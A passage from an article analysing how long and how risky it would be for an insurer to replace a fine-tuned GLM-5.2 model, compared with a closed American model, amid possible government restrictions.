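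Testing takes far longer, because people have to do much of it. If a claims specialist needs ten minutes to check a draft reply, 500 test cases take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The first version of the replacement will probably get some kinds of claim wrong that GLM-5.2 got right, so the insurer adjusts the prompts, retrains and tests again. Three rounds take about six weeks, not counting security tests and legal review. DoorDash's figure of six months to replace a deeply embedded model is therefore believable, and so is an afternoon for a programmer who only uses GLM-5.2 in a coding agent.

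The insurer can shorten the move by keeping the letters, approved answers and test cases in plain text rather than in one model's format. It could also run the tests on an American model every few months, so it knows what a switch would involve before a client or government demands one.

### The same insurer with a closed American model

Most of this work would be the same if the insurer had fine-tuned a closed American model and had to leave it. The insurer would be worse off in one way, because its fine-tuned model would exist only on the developer's servers. It would lose that model when the developer retired the underlying one, so it would have to move on the developer's schedule. With GLM-5.2, it can run the old and new models side by side for as long as the law allows.

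Buying an American model does not remove the risk from Washington either. The order on Claude Fable 5 left customers without the model overnight, and in July only selected American organisations could use its sister model, Mythos. A ban on Chinese models would probably come with more warning, since Congress and the agencies have debated one in public for months. The insurer's downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would also keep working while it looked for a replacement.

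A closed American model such as Claude or GPT carries less risk of being ruled out because of its origin. Federal clients will not reject it as Chinese, and Beijing has no say over its next version. A contractor that depends on government work should give that lower risk more weight than the ability to keep an old model. For an insurer without federal clients, GLM-5.2 carries less risk of a sudden cut-off than a closed model, provided that the insurer has its own copy or a host that will keep serving the model, and has kept what it needs to switch away from it.
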